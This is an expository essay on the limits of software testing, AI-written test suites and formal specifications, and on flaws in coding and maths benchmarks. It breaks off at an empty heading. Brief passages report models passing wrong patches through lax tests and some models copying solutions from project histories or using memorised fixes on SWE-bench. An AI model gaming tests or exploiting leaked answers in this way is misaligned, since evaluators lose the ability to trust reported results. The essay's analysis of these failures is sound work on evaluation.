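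Blum and Hardt developed the Ladder method in 2015 for machine learning competitions, where teams submit repeatedly to a public leaderboard. It reports a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. If scores are multiples of 5 percentage points, the record of 100 rounds can take about 3 × 10²² forms, far fewer than before, and about 5,500 tests are enough. A revised version of *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) says that Blum and Hardt's own analysis also relies on the record having a short description.

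In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) warn that analysts who repeatedly use the same held-out data can easily overfit to it, and they offer a method for reusing it safely. Part of their work builds on differential privacy, which limits how much any single data point can affect a published result. For a test suite, this would mean that the feedback reveals little about any one test.

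A simpler protection is to hold some tests back until the end. A single finished program needs only 300 of them at an error rate of 1%. If the developer uses failures on these tests to revise the program, the tests are no longer independent of it, and the next version needs new ones.

All this concerns what a tester can guarantee, but feedback doesn't always do the damage it could. Zhang's small model lost nothing measurable from training against a leaky suite. But without the guarantee, someone has to measure any damage each time.

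### When the tests differ from real use

Rivest points out that the guarantee covers a program's performance on the same distribution of inputs that supplied the examples. Suppose one kind of input makes up 10% of real use but only 0.1% of the tests, and a program fails on all inputs of that kind. A tester who drew from real use would need 30 tests to reduce the risk of missing the failure to the usual 5%. With the distorted mix, it takes about 3,000. If the tests contain no such inputs, as when a sorting suite has only short lists and the program fails on long ones, adding more tests from the same mix will not expose the failure.

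The tests also have to be independent. A hundred tests that differ only in a customer's name are little better than one if the program ignores the name. Developers' suites often contain clusters of similar tests, since people tend to write several around a bug they have just fixed. The number of tests in a suite can therefore be a poor value for *m*.

More random inputs don't help either when the oracle is weak, like the order check that accepts an empty list, or when nobody has decided what the program should do, as with many of the disputed SWE-bench patches.

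### Separating a program from every rival

A program that is almost right can pass random tests. A stricter goal is a set of tests that only the correct program passes. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, study the smallest such set. In their model, a teacher who knows the correct rule picks examples until no other rule in a given class fits them. The "teaching dimension" of the class is the number of examples needed for its hardest rule.

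For some classes of programs, a few tests can rule out every rival. Suppose a machine has 20 switches and should start whenever three particular ones are on, and only then. The rivals are the programs that require some other set of switches, and there are about a million of them. Four tests rule them all out. If the machine starts with only the three required switches on, it needs no others. If it doesn't start in the other three tests, which each turn off a different one of the required switches, it needs all three. Passing about 1,700 random tests would show only that the program is probably right on 99% of inputs.

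Goldman and Kearns show that 2 + 2*d* tests are enough for a program that should accept an item only when each of *d* whole-number measurements falls within its own range. Two tests are at opposite corners of the permitted region, and the others are just outside its edges. This supports the common advice to test boundary values, at least when the faults are wrong boundaries.

Now suppose the machine should start at every setting, and each rival fails to start at exactly one setting. Each test exposes at most one rival, so the tester has to try all 1,048,576 settings. With *n* switches, the tester needs 2^*n* tests. For 64 switches, testing would take 585 years at a billion tests a second.

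In this class, one test would expose any given rival if the tester knew which setting to try, but ruling out every rival takes many tests. The random bound avoids the need for those tests by allowing the rivals, since each is wrong on only one input in 2^*n*.

The number of tests needed can grow exponentially even for ordinary rules. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, proves this for fairly short formulas that combine conditions using only "and" and "or". The switch rule with four tests used only "and".

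Limiting the rivals can reduce the number of tests again. Suppose the machine should start if all the switches on any one of *k* lists are on, and the lists contain *ℓ* entries in total. Goldman and Kearns show that *ℓ* + *k* tests are enough if the rivals also have at most *k* lists. They call this limit crucial, because the teacher can't use examples to enforce it. A rival with one extra list might start the machine at a single untested setting. Simao and Petrenko's finite suites depend on a "fault domain" in the same way.

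### Why no general method can find these tests

Finding the smallest suite can be hard even with a complete list of rivals. Goldman and Kearns show that it is equivalent to the set cover problem, where each test "covers" the rivals it exposes and the tester wants the fewest tests that cover them all. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A tester can get reasonably close by repeatedly choosing the test that exposes the most remaining rivals, which gives a suite longer than the shortest one by at most a logarithmic factor.

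The obstacle is more fundamental when the tests must rule out arbitrary programs. Budd and Angluin (1982) asked when test data can show that a program is correct, and whether a computer can generate or recognise such data. They related these questions to deciding whether two programs are equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every input. Bergadano and Gunetti (1996) connect the first of Budd and Angluin's two notions of correctness to testing a program against an executable specification, a second program that gives the right answers.

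An example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose program A returns 0 for every number *k*. Program B runs a third program for *k* steps and returns 1 if that program has stopped by then, and 0 otherwise. If the third program never stops, A and B are equivalent, so no tests are needed to separate them. If it does stop, a single test with a large enough *k* separates them.

So a suite of at most one test is always enough to separate A from B. But a method that could find this suite for every choice of the third program could also determine whether that program ever stops, which Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do. An adequate suite can therefore be very small even when there is no general way to compute it. A tester can still find one in particular cases, as with the switches.

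### Why each new bug costs more than the last

The calculations so far concern which programs a suite rules out. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured what happens when testers keep looking for bugs in the same software. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes or other obvious failures. They ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs for more than four CPU-years in total.

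Adding machines greatly reduced the time needed to find the same bugs. In a set of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, one machine took 5 hours and 40 minutes on average to expose what 512 machines would expose in under a minute. But finding steadily more bugs in the same time required exponentially more machines, because each doubling added roughly the same number of bugs. A straight-line fit against the logarithm of the number of machines explained over 97% of the variation in vulnerabilities found.

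Böhme and Falk simulated running hundreds of machines together by dividing the recorded times, so a bug found after 64 minutes on one machine counted as found after one minute on 64. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly, so real machines would take longer.

The paper illustrates the result with an imaginary case in which Google uses 100 times as many machines as before and finds five new bugs. After Google fixes them, according to the paper, an attacker with twice Google's machines would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another. That seems too low by the paper's own rule, because a hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, so five bugs is about 0.75 per doubling.

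The number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of bugs found because some bugs are far rarer than others. Suppose a program has 20 bugs. One input in two triggers the first, one in four the second, one in eight the third, and so on, down to about one in a million for the last. A thousand random inputs will expose roughly the first ten bugs, and another thousand will reach the eleventh. The twentieth takes about a million. In a simulation with 1,000 bugs whose frequencies varied in a similar way, Böhme and Falk found the same pattern as in their data. They note that the rule fails if all bugs are equally likely, or if there is only one.

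This is consistent with the formula in which the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates searched. That growth assumes a fixed error rate, *e*. Böhme and Falk keep the software the same and look for ever rarer failures, so *e* shrinks. Since the formula divides by *e*, it also predicts that halving the error rate doubles the number of tests.

Showing that a program usually works takes far fewer tests than finding every bug. In the 20-bug example, if the developer fixes the ten most common bugs, the other ten together affect about one input in 1,000. By the formula, it takes about 3,000 tests to show that a single program's error rate is no higher than that. A 95% chance of hitting the rarest bug takes about 3.1 million.

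Choosing inputs better can reduce the number of tests needed. Böhme and Falk conclude that testers need smarter fuzzers rather than just more machines, and a researcher they quote says that a fuzzer that knows the grammar of its inputs can cover more code with a fraction of the computing power. For example, the UTF-16 files that trigger Bun's regression are presumably rare in ordinary use, but a tester who generated UTF-16 files with the right marker and random lengths would hit the bug in about half of the tests. Passing such tests wouldn't be enough to estimate the error rate in ordinary use, because the inputs no longer resemble ordinary ones.

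## Can AI systems write the missing tests and specifications?

Random inputs usually miss rare failures, so someone has to think of inputs that trigger them and work out the right outputs. AI systems can now do this well for short contest problems with a known solution, but much less well for whole programs that come with only a written description.

### Writing a suite from a description alone

In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write complete test suites for 165 of the command-line programs in ProgramBench. Each agent got a specification, typically about 5,600 words long, but no code or internet access. The team derived the specifications from the programs' existing tests, so the specifications describe every behaviour those tests check.

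To score the suites, the team made an average of 74 mutants per program. Each mutant breaks one requirement in the specification and leaves the rest of the program working as far as possible. The existing tests detect every mutant, because the team discarded any that the intended test missed. For 73% of the mutants, only one existing test detects the fault.

The same agents also wrote programs from the same specifications, and the team ran the existing tests on them:

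| Model | Mutants its suites detect | Its tests that the original program passes | Existing tests its programs pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

Many of the missed faults needed a combination of inputs that no test tried. One mutant of ast-grep, a tool for searching code, ignores the second of two files it is told to search. Opus 5 caught it with a two-file test, but Sol only tested one file at a time. Other tests had the right input but checked the output too loosely. Another ast-grep mutant produces a script for the wrong command shell. Opus 5's test requested that script but checked only that the result was long and mentioned some commands, so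 the mutant passed.

Sol's suites were about a fifth the size of the existing ones, while Opus 5's were only 9% smaller. More reasoning raised Sol's score from 31.3% at a low setting to 46.5% at the highest setting tested, at about five times the cost.

Combining suites from different models helped less. Of the mutants pooled across all programs, Opus 5's suites detected 54%, and adding the suites from Sol and Gemini raised this to 59%. The three models tended to miss the same mutants. If their misses had been independent, about 18% of the mutants would have escaped all three suites, but 41% did.

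These results also depend on unusually detailed specifications. For 30 programs with extensive official documentation, Egashira and colleagues gave Sol that documentation instead, and its score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

### Is testing harder than building?

Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they can't verify. Opus 5's scores of 55.5% for testing and 91.8% for building aren't directly comparable, because they are percentages of different things.

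A typical existing suite has 679 tests, so a program that passes 91.8% of them fails about 56. A typical mutant fails one or two. The testers therefore had to find much smaller faults than the ones the agents left in their own programs. The building score would be far lower if only programs that passed every test counted. In ProgramBench, where agents could run the original program but did not have these specifications, no agent produced a program that passed every test.

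A programmer can also meet a requirement without thinking about it. Someone who writes a loop over all the files will handle the second file correctly, but a tester gets credit for it only by writing a test with more than one file. We also have no human score to compare against. The existing suites score 100% by definition, so we don't know how many mutants a skilled person would detect from the specification alone.

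A suite that detects 55.5% of such mutants may still reject most bad programs. If a program has five independent faults, each as hard to detect as a mutant, the suite has only a 1.7% chance (0.445⁵) of missing them all. The suite is much less reliable for confirming that a nearly finished program is correct. If each of a generator's wrong programs has just one such fault, 44.5% of them pass (*f* = 44.5%), and the suite provides at most 1.2 bits.

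Even this assumes that the suite accepts every correct program, but 3.9% of Opus 5's tests fail on the original program. In a suite of 600 tests, that is about 23 false alarms. Egashira and colleagues used the original program to remove such tests before counting detected mutants. The developer of a new program has no original to run the tests on and would have to decide, for each failure, whether the program or the test is wrong.

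### Auditing a contest site's official tests

Agents did much better in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, August 2026), which covers 106 problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site. For each problem, five agents saw the statement and one correct human solution, but not the official tests or the submissions their own tests would run on. The comparison used at most 50 inputs per problem from each agent.

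The first comparison used 26,682 submissions that AtCoder had rejected. Excluding programs whose only fault was being too slow, a rerun of the official tests detected 93.6% of the rejected submissions, and the agents' suites detected 91.9% to 93.2%. The same number of random inputs detected about 83%.

The agents' test suites also exposed faults that the official tests had missed. Among 20,375 accepted submissions, Codex with GPT-5.4 found 589 that were wrong. The five agents each found between 514 and 597, and together they found 906, or 4.4% of the submissions. Adding agents helped a lot here, unlike in *TestSuiteBench*.

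A submission that disagrees with one reference solution isn't necessarily wrong, so Xie and colleagues put each apparent failure through several checks:

- Eight accepted solutions had to agree on the expected output.
- A separate program, which a language model wrote from the problem statement alone, had to confirm that the problem allowed the input. If a problem promises a network without loops, for example, a submission may fail on a network with a loop and still be correct.
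- A sample of 80 accepted submissions per problem voted on the disputed outputs.
- Differences caused only by rounding didn't count.

Codex's suites produced 729 reproducible failures. The vote removed 125 and the rounding check another 15, which left 589. All but two of the 125 came from a single problem, where the eight solutions had agreed on outputs that most of the other accepted submissions contradicted, so agreement among several solutions is good evidence but not proof. The team then rechecked all 589 cases with newly written solvers, which never contradicted the expected outputs.

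Checking the inputs mattered even more. Across the five agents, it removed 1,094 submissions that had failed only on inputs the problem didn't allow. Without this check, the total would have roughly doubled, and most of the added "bugs" would have been the testers' mistakes.

According to Xie and colleagues, the official tests were still better than Codex's suites if only one of the two is used. The official tests rejected 1,136 submissions that Codex's suites passed. But this number can't be compared directly with the 589, because each comes from a set of submissions that the official tests had already sorted.

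The models may have seen these problems during training, because AtCoder published them earlier. To rule this out, the team also used 41 Codeforces problems published after the tested model's training cutoff. With 50 inputs per problem, the agent's suites caught 95.2% of 63 wrong solutions, compared with 80.9% for the best of five other methods. The 63 exclude wrong solutions that no method caught, so the true share could be lower for every method.

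### Strengthening tests with the fix at hand

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repaired test suites to train coding agents with. Like those in SWE-bench, each task has an issue, a set of tests and a known fix. The usual check, that the tests fail before the fix and pass after it, left 17,861 tasks. An agent running Qwen3.8-27B then probed the tests by writing patches. In 5,351 tasks (30%), it found a plausible but wrong patch that passed.

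In one task, the image library Pillow crashed when inverting a black-and-white image. The only test that covered the fault called the function without checking the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged passed.

Another agent running the same model then strengthened these 5,351 suites. It could see the fix, but its instructions allowed only checks that followed from the issue or from the program's established public behaviour. SWE-ABS, the tool that strengthened SWE-bench's tests, also had access to the fix.

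The agent produced 4,909 revised suites (91.7%) that the fixed code passes and the original code fails. This is a weak standard: the old suites also met it, so it doesn't show that a revised suite rejects the wrong patches that used to pass. Liu and colleagues later added a check for this, but they have run it on only 20 tasks. In 114 of the accepted cases, the agent wrote a new test that never became part of the grading.

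The training results are stronger evidence that the new tests were better. The team trained Qwen3.5-4B on 4,889 of these tasks, once with the original tests as the reward and once with the strengthened ones. The model trained with the strengthened tests solved 59.1% of the held-out SWE-bench Verified problems after 200 steps, while the one trained with the original tests reached at most 55.5% in 350 steps, although it appeared to master more of its training tasks.

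Liu and colleagues trained an agent that works on software over many steps, which is the kind of experiment Gupta and Joshi couldn't find for their review. Their result also differs from Zhang's, in which a leaky test suite did no measurable harm. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues used only tasks whose tests a known wrong patch could pass. But most of their comparisons rest on a single run, and the SWE-bench tests used to evaluate the models also pass some wrong patches.

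### Is it the reference solution or the kind of task?

The three studies gave their agents different help and measured success differently:

| Study | What the agent had | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues | A specification | Detecting a mutant with one broken requirement | 55.5% for the best agent |
| Xie and colleagues | A problem statement and one correct solution | Detecting a submission that AtCoder had rejected | 91.9% to 93.2% |
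| Liu and colleagues | An issue, the old tests and the fix | Writing a suite that the fix passes and the original code fails | 91.7% of suites |

In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol run the original program while it wrote its tests, giving it a reference solution that supplied the correct output for any input. The share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of mutants detected rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Sol could already work out most of the correct outputs without the program, and its tests missed mutants mainly because of the inputs it chose.

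The kind of task probably explains more. A contest program reads one input and produces one output, so almost every test exercises most of the code. The faults are also easier to expose, since 50 random inputs detected about 83% of the rejected submissions. A command-line program has hundreds of separate behaviours, and a test of one gives little information about the others. The mutants were also built to be hard to detect, so part of the difference comes from how the studies chose their faults.

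The reference solution may still be important despite this result. Sol could run the original program but not read it, while the AtCoder agents had their solution's source code and could look for the cases it handles separately. The result also comes from one model that wrote small suites. A better experiment would withhold the solution from the AtCoder agents or give the *TestSuiteBench* agents the source code.

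Correct solutions also help confirm what a test finds, even if they don't help much in choosing inputs. Xie and colleagues used eight accepted solutions per problem for this confirmation, although three would have been enough for all 589 cases. Such solutions are available when someone has already solved the task, as in benchmarks and training data, but not when an agent writes a new kind of program.

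### What a proof checks

A formal proof avoids the problem of choosing inputs. The programmer writes a formal specification, which states in mathematical language what the program must do. A proof checker such as Lean then accepts the program only with a valid proof that the program meets the specification for every allowed input. If the proof checker works correctly, there are no false accepts relative to that specification.

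But the specification may leave something out. If a sorting specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list can be proved to meet it. Much of the remaining gap between passing the check and doing the task therefore moves from the tests to the specification.

One way to judge an AI-written specification is to see which wrong programs it rejects. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) did this for postconditions, which are statements that must hold after a piece of code has run, in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* They checked whether each postcondition accepts the correct program, and also measured the share of wrong programs it rejects. The second measure is needed because the statement "true" is a correct postcondition for any program but rejects nothing.

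They collected the wrong programs by having language models attempt each task and keeping the distinct failures, because small edits to a correct program, as in ordinary mutation testing, might not resemble real mistakes. The resulting score is close to 1 − *f* for those models, except that it counts each distinct mistake once, however often the models make it.

GPT-4, a much older model than those in the other studies, wrote correct postconditions for up to 96% of the problems. On average, these rejected up to 81% of the wrong programs. Endres and colleagues evaluated the postconditions by running tests, so even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a postcondition rejects every wrong program.

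### Testing a specification with altered outputs

In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) proposed a way to test a specification without needing any wrong programs. The method starts with test inputs and their correct outputs, changes each output in up to five ways, and uses an automatic verifier to see which of the changed outputs the specification rejects.

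One task was to find the elements that two lists share. For the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, the answer is 4 and 5. GPT-4's specification required every element of the output to occur in both lists, with no repeats. Human reviewers had labelled it "strong", but it scored only 0.6 because it accepted an output with just 4 or just 5. It would accept an empty list too. A correct specification would also require every element that is in both lists to occur in the output.

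Lahiri applied the method to 64 specifications, and the scores mostly agreed with the human labels. But at least three specifications labelled "strong" were too weak. The method also exposed errors in the tests, one of which gave the cube of 5 as 25. Lahiri, like Endres and colleagues, calls the ability to reject wrong results "completeness", but under the definitions above, it is soundness.

Altering outputs tests the specification only on the chosen inputs. A specification could reject every altered output for lists of four numbers and still accept any output for an empty list. The proof had removed the difficulty of choosing test inputs, and this method brings some of it back, although a specification is usually shorter than a program and easier to inspect.

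### When the reference specification is wrong

Newer benchmarks compare a model's specification with a reference that people have written or checked. *VERINA* (2025), a set of programming tasks in Lean, first uses language models to try to prove that the new specification agrees with the reference. It also uses test cases to check whether the specification accepts wrong outputs or rejects correct ones.

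*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter standard, requiring proofs instead of test cases. For each of 161 short problems, a model must write a specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. It must then write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed both parts for only one problem.

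This method relies entirely on the reference specifications. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found that 80 of the 161 were arguably wrong. They used agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 to look for errors, then sent the findings to the benchmark's creators, who accepted all of them.

Most of these errors (48) came from translating the requirement into Lean. A common one was writing "and" instead of "if". Suppose a program has to return the largest number in a list, provided the list isn't empty. The specification "the list isn't empty *and* the output is its largest number" is false for an empty list whatever the program does, so no program can meet it. Other specifications were too weak or were based on a misreading of the task.

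Flawed specifications didn't stop the agents from producing valid proofs. Claude proved programs correct for 104 problems, but the reference specification was flawed in 34 of them. Some of those 34 programs may still do what the task asks. The proof checker accepted all 104 proofs, so acceptance alone couldn't show which specifications were right.

Attempting proofs revealed only about half of the flawed references, while comparing the references with newly written specifications revealed most of them. This suggests that AI-written specifications can be useful even when they aren't reliable enough to use directly. If two independently written specifications disagree, at least one may be wrong, and a person can examine an input where they differ.

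*CLEVER*'s equivalence test can also mislead. It counts two specifications as equivalent if no program can satisfy either one, and Claude passed this way on two problems. In another 13 problems, the description had more than one defensible reading, so a reasonable specification could fail because it didn't match the reference. Similarly, reviewers couldn't judge some SWE-bench patches because the issue left the required behaviour open.

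The agents' own specifications seem to have been fairly good. Of the 157 problems with no defect that made them infeasible, Claude produced a specification judged valid and a program proved to meet it for 151 (96.2%). But the agents judged validity themselves, and Sosso and colleagues checked Claude's results only for evident errors. The problems come from HumanEval, so each asks for one short function. Agents that can specify such a function may still struggle with a program whose description runs to thousands of words.

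### Where verified systems still failed

Larger verified systems have other weak points. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examines IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Distributed systems run on several computers that must stay consistent even when messages get lost or machines crash.

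They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and the operating system, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications. None was in the protocol implementations that the proofs covered, although the team searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for such bugs.

The shim layer bugs came from false assumptions about the environment the code ran in. Verdi, for example, assumed that the operating system would deliver each client's request in one piece, so it crashed when only part of one arrived. It also deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data. Even a verified function could fail, because the proof didn't cover memory use. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack space and crashed another server.

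Two of the bugs in the verification tools could make incorrect programs pass, so even avoiding false accepts depends on unverified software. One of the specification bugs, in a sample client for Chapar, was an assertion that repeated a condition the program had just tested, so it was always true and checked nothing.

The sample is small, and the systems are prototypes. Still, the proofs seem to have worked where they applied. The faults were concentrated in interface components that typically had a few hundred lines, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests these unverified parts, and it can detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

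The toolkit also tests specifications by disabling parts of the program and checking whether the proof still succeeds. This is mutation testing with a specification in place of a test suite. The team demonstrated IronFleet's specification bug this way, changing seven lines so that the server no longer ignored duplicate requests. The program still passed verification, even though the server could now carry out a request twice if a client resent it after a lost message. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and didn't consider this protection part of what they had promised. They added a comment to the source code to make that clear.

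## Do better checkers keep pace with stronger generators?

The progress that lets AI systems write useful tests also makes them stronger generators. Whether checkers keep pace depends partly on which tasks people then give those generators.

### What keeping pace requires

Rearranging the precision formula gives the highest *f* that still allows a chosen precision *P*:

*f = t × p/(1 − p) × (1 − P)/P*

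If a user wants 90% of accepted solutions to be correct, and the checker passes every correct one (*t* = 1), the limits are:

| Chance that a sample is correct | Highest *f* for 90% precision |
|---|---|
| 90% | 100% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 0.11% |
| 0.01% | 0.0011% |

When *p* is small, *f* has to fall almost in proportion to it. If a task becomes a hundred times harder for a generator, the checker can accept only about a hundredth as many of its mistakes.

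On a fixed set of tasks, a stronger generator relaxes this limit because it raises *p*. In the SWE-bench Verified scores from Yu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's odds of writing a correct patch were 6.8 times GPT-4o's, and its *f* was 5.1 times as high. Because the odds increased by a larger factor than *f*, precision rose from 72% to 78% with the same tests.

But people also give stronger models harder work. Suppose Claude moves to tasks where it succeeds only 16.8% of the time, as GPT-4o did on the old ones, and its *f* stays at 39%. Precision falls to 34%, and the tests would have to cut *f* to 7.7% to bring it back to 72%. If tasks get harder as fast as generators improve, *p* stays constant and the checker only has to hold *f* steady to maintain precision.

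Even that takes work, because stronger models make more plausible mistakes. *Variation in Verification* (2025) suggests that they carry an early mistake consistently through their reasoning, whereas weak models contradict themselves. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without reference answers whose *f* rose from 32% to 83% as the generator got stronger. It also rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. By the formula, halving *t* halves the *f* that a user can tolerate.

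### The case that checkers keep up

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that many tasks are much easier to check than to solve. A sudoku takes much longer to fill in than to check. People can also make checking easier through preparation, such as writing an answer key or a good set of tests.

His "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. He lists five conditions that help: people agree on what a good solution is, checking is fast, many solutions can be checked at once, the verdict closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked. He expects AI to solve any solvable problem that meets all five within a few years.

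The fourth condition assumes a checker with a small gap, so the law doesn't predict that checkers will improve. Wei supports the law by pointing out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, but he also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The benchmark record therefore leaves out many tasks that are hard to check.

Wei gives counterexamples too. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and testing whether a new diet is healthy takes years, although anyone can invent one. One of his favourable examples is doubtful. He says a layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works. A layperson can see that photos load, but would probably miss a bug that shows private messages to strangers.

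Another argument for checkers is that tests accumulate. Once someone has found an input that breaks a program, anyone can confirm the fault by running the program on that input, and the input can stay in the suite as a test. For a given generator, a valid new test can lower *f* but never raise it.

This works best for software that people maintain for years. Tests for one program are often useless for another, so a new kind of program may start with none. Skill at writing tests does carry over, so it matters whether AI testers improve as fast as AI coders.

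### The case that a gap remains

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, is more sceptical about checking. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he contrasts his views with those of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Wentworth says Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy in some sense, which would make delegating work to AI viable. Christiano's own summary, that verification is easier than generation, is a weaker claim. Even if checking takes a tenth of the work of solving, a task that takes a thousand times as much work to solve could also take a thousand times as much to check.

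In an extreme case, checking is harder than generating: it is trivial to write a program that stops, but no general method can tell for every program whether it stops. A user can instead reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. This avoids false accepts but causes false rejects, and it works if the generator can write solutions that are easy to check. Requiring a formal proof is a strict version of the same policy.

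Unwritten demands are harder to avoid. Alperen Keles points out that people usually check for more than they write down as tests, and doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system. A stronger generator may guess more of these demands even if the checker has not improved, which would fit the smaller gaps of stronger models in SpecBench.

The remaining faults also become rarer and harder to find, as the fuzzing results showed. This matters most when a generator searches for any output that passes the checker.

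### What repeated repairs found

SWE-bench is a good test of whether repairs accumulate. For the first repair, in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports a further audit of 138 of these tasks, which OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

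- 35.5% had tests that required particular implementation details.
- 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description didn't mention.
- 5.1% had other problems.

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another, the developers had fixed three issues at once. The task describes only one, but the tests check all three.

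These flaws mainly cause false rejects, partly because of how the audit's tasks were chosen. If a task's tests accept wrong patches, o3 is more likely to pass it consistently, which would keep it out of the audit. The 59.4% is 82 of the 138 audited tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The audit didn't cover the other 362.

False rejects also make up a growing share of failures as models improve, even if the tests stay the same, so a suite that is useful for weak models can be misleading for strong ones. Suppose a suite rejects every wrong patch and 10% of correct ones. About 2% of failures are false rejects for a model that writes a correct patch 20% of the time, compared with 47% for a model that does so 90% of the time.

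OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4%) broken, while a separate review with five engineers per task counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall.

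Again, most of the problems were overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions, all of which could cause false rejects. Tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the main problem in only 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents, and 9.4% according to the engineers. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit that found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests. OpenAI's figures are close to this if we exclude tasks whose main problem was lax tests, at 23.3% for the agents and 24.7% for the engineers.

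The audit may have missed many false accepts, which are easy to overlook because they look like successes. On SWE-bench Verified, the strengthened tests from SWE-ABS rejected at least one previously accepted patch in half of the tasks. However, that was a different benchmark, and a reviewer may not call a suite broken for missing one fault.

A broken task isn't always impossible, either. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, but a model that failed every task the agents judged broken because of a misleading description or unfair tests could score at most 76.7%. The top-scoring model must therefore have passed some of those tasks.

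Lucky guesses and access to the answers may each explain part of this. *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* (The Decoder) reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the model had memorized from later release notes but the task didn't state. An overly strict test can reject a correct solution written from the task description and accept one based on a memorized fix, so *t* depends on the generator as well.

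### Errors in an answer key

The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath had similar flaws, although its checker compares answers rather than running tests. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, originally had experts review a random sample of problems a second time, and they found errors in about one in 20. In May 2026, a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch released an update in June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

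The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which together make up 42% of the original 350. The earlier reviewers may have used a narrower definition of an error, but the difference is large enough to suggest their estimate was much too low.

A wrong answer key rejects every correct answer and accepts only the wrong answer it lists, so most of the resulting errors should be false rejects. Consistent with this, the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar, according to a summary by Backlist.

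OpenAI says newer models make such flaws easier to detect. The FrontierMath review supports this and is good evidence that stronger AI can improve checkers. But in both cases people still had to confirm the findings, and the errors had already affected published scores.

### How stricter tests can backfire

Correcting a lax suite can make it too strict. Suppose a suite passes every correct solution (*t* = 1) and 10% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.1). If a new test halves *f* but also rejects a fifth of the correct solutions, *t/f* rises from 10 to 16, so precision improves. If it rejects 60% of the correct solutions, *t/f* falls to 8, so precision drops. In a benchmark, rejecting even a fifth of the correct solutions would make models look less capable than they are.

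Language models often write tests that reject correct solutions. In *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025), tests from a simple prompt usually had the right expected output but rarely exposed a fault. Asking the model for tests that would break a faulty program exposed more faults, but more of the expected outputs were wrong. Inputs that are likely to expose a fault often make the right output harder to work out. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which models wrote tests to repair weak suites, and 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected even the reference patch.

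### Scoring programs instead of rejecting them

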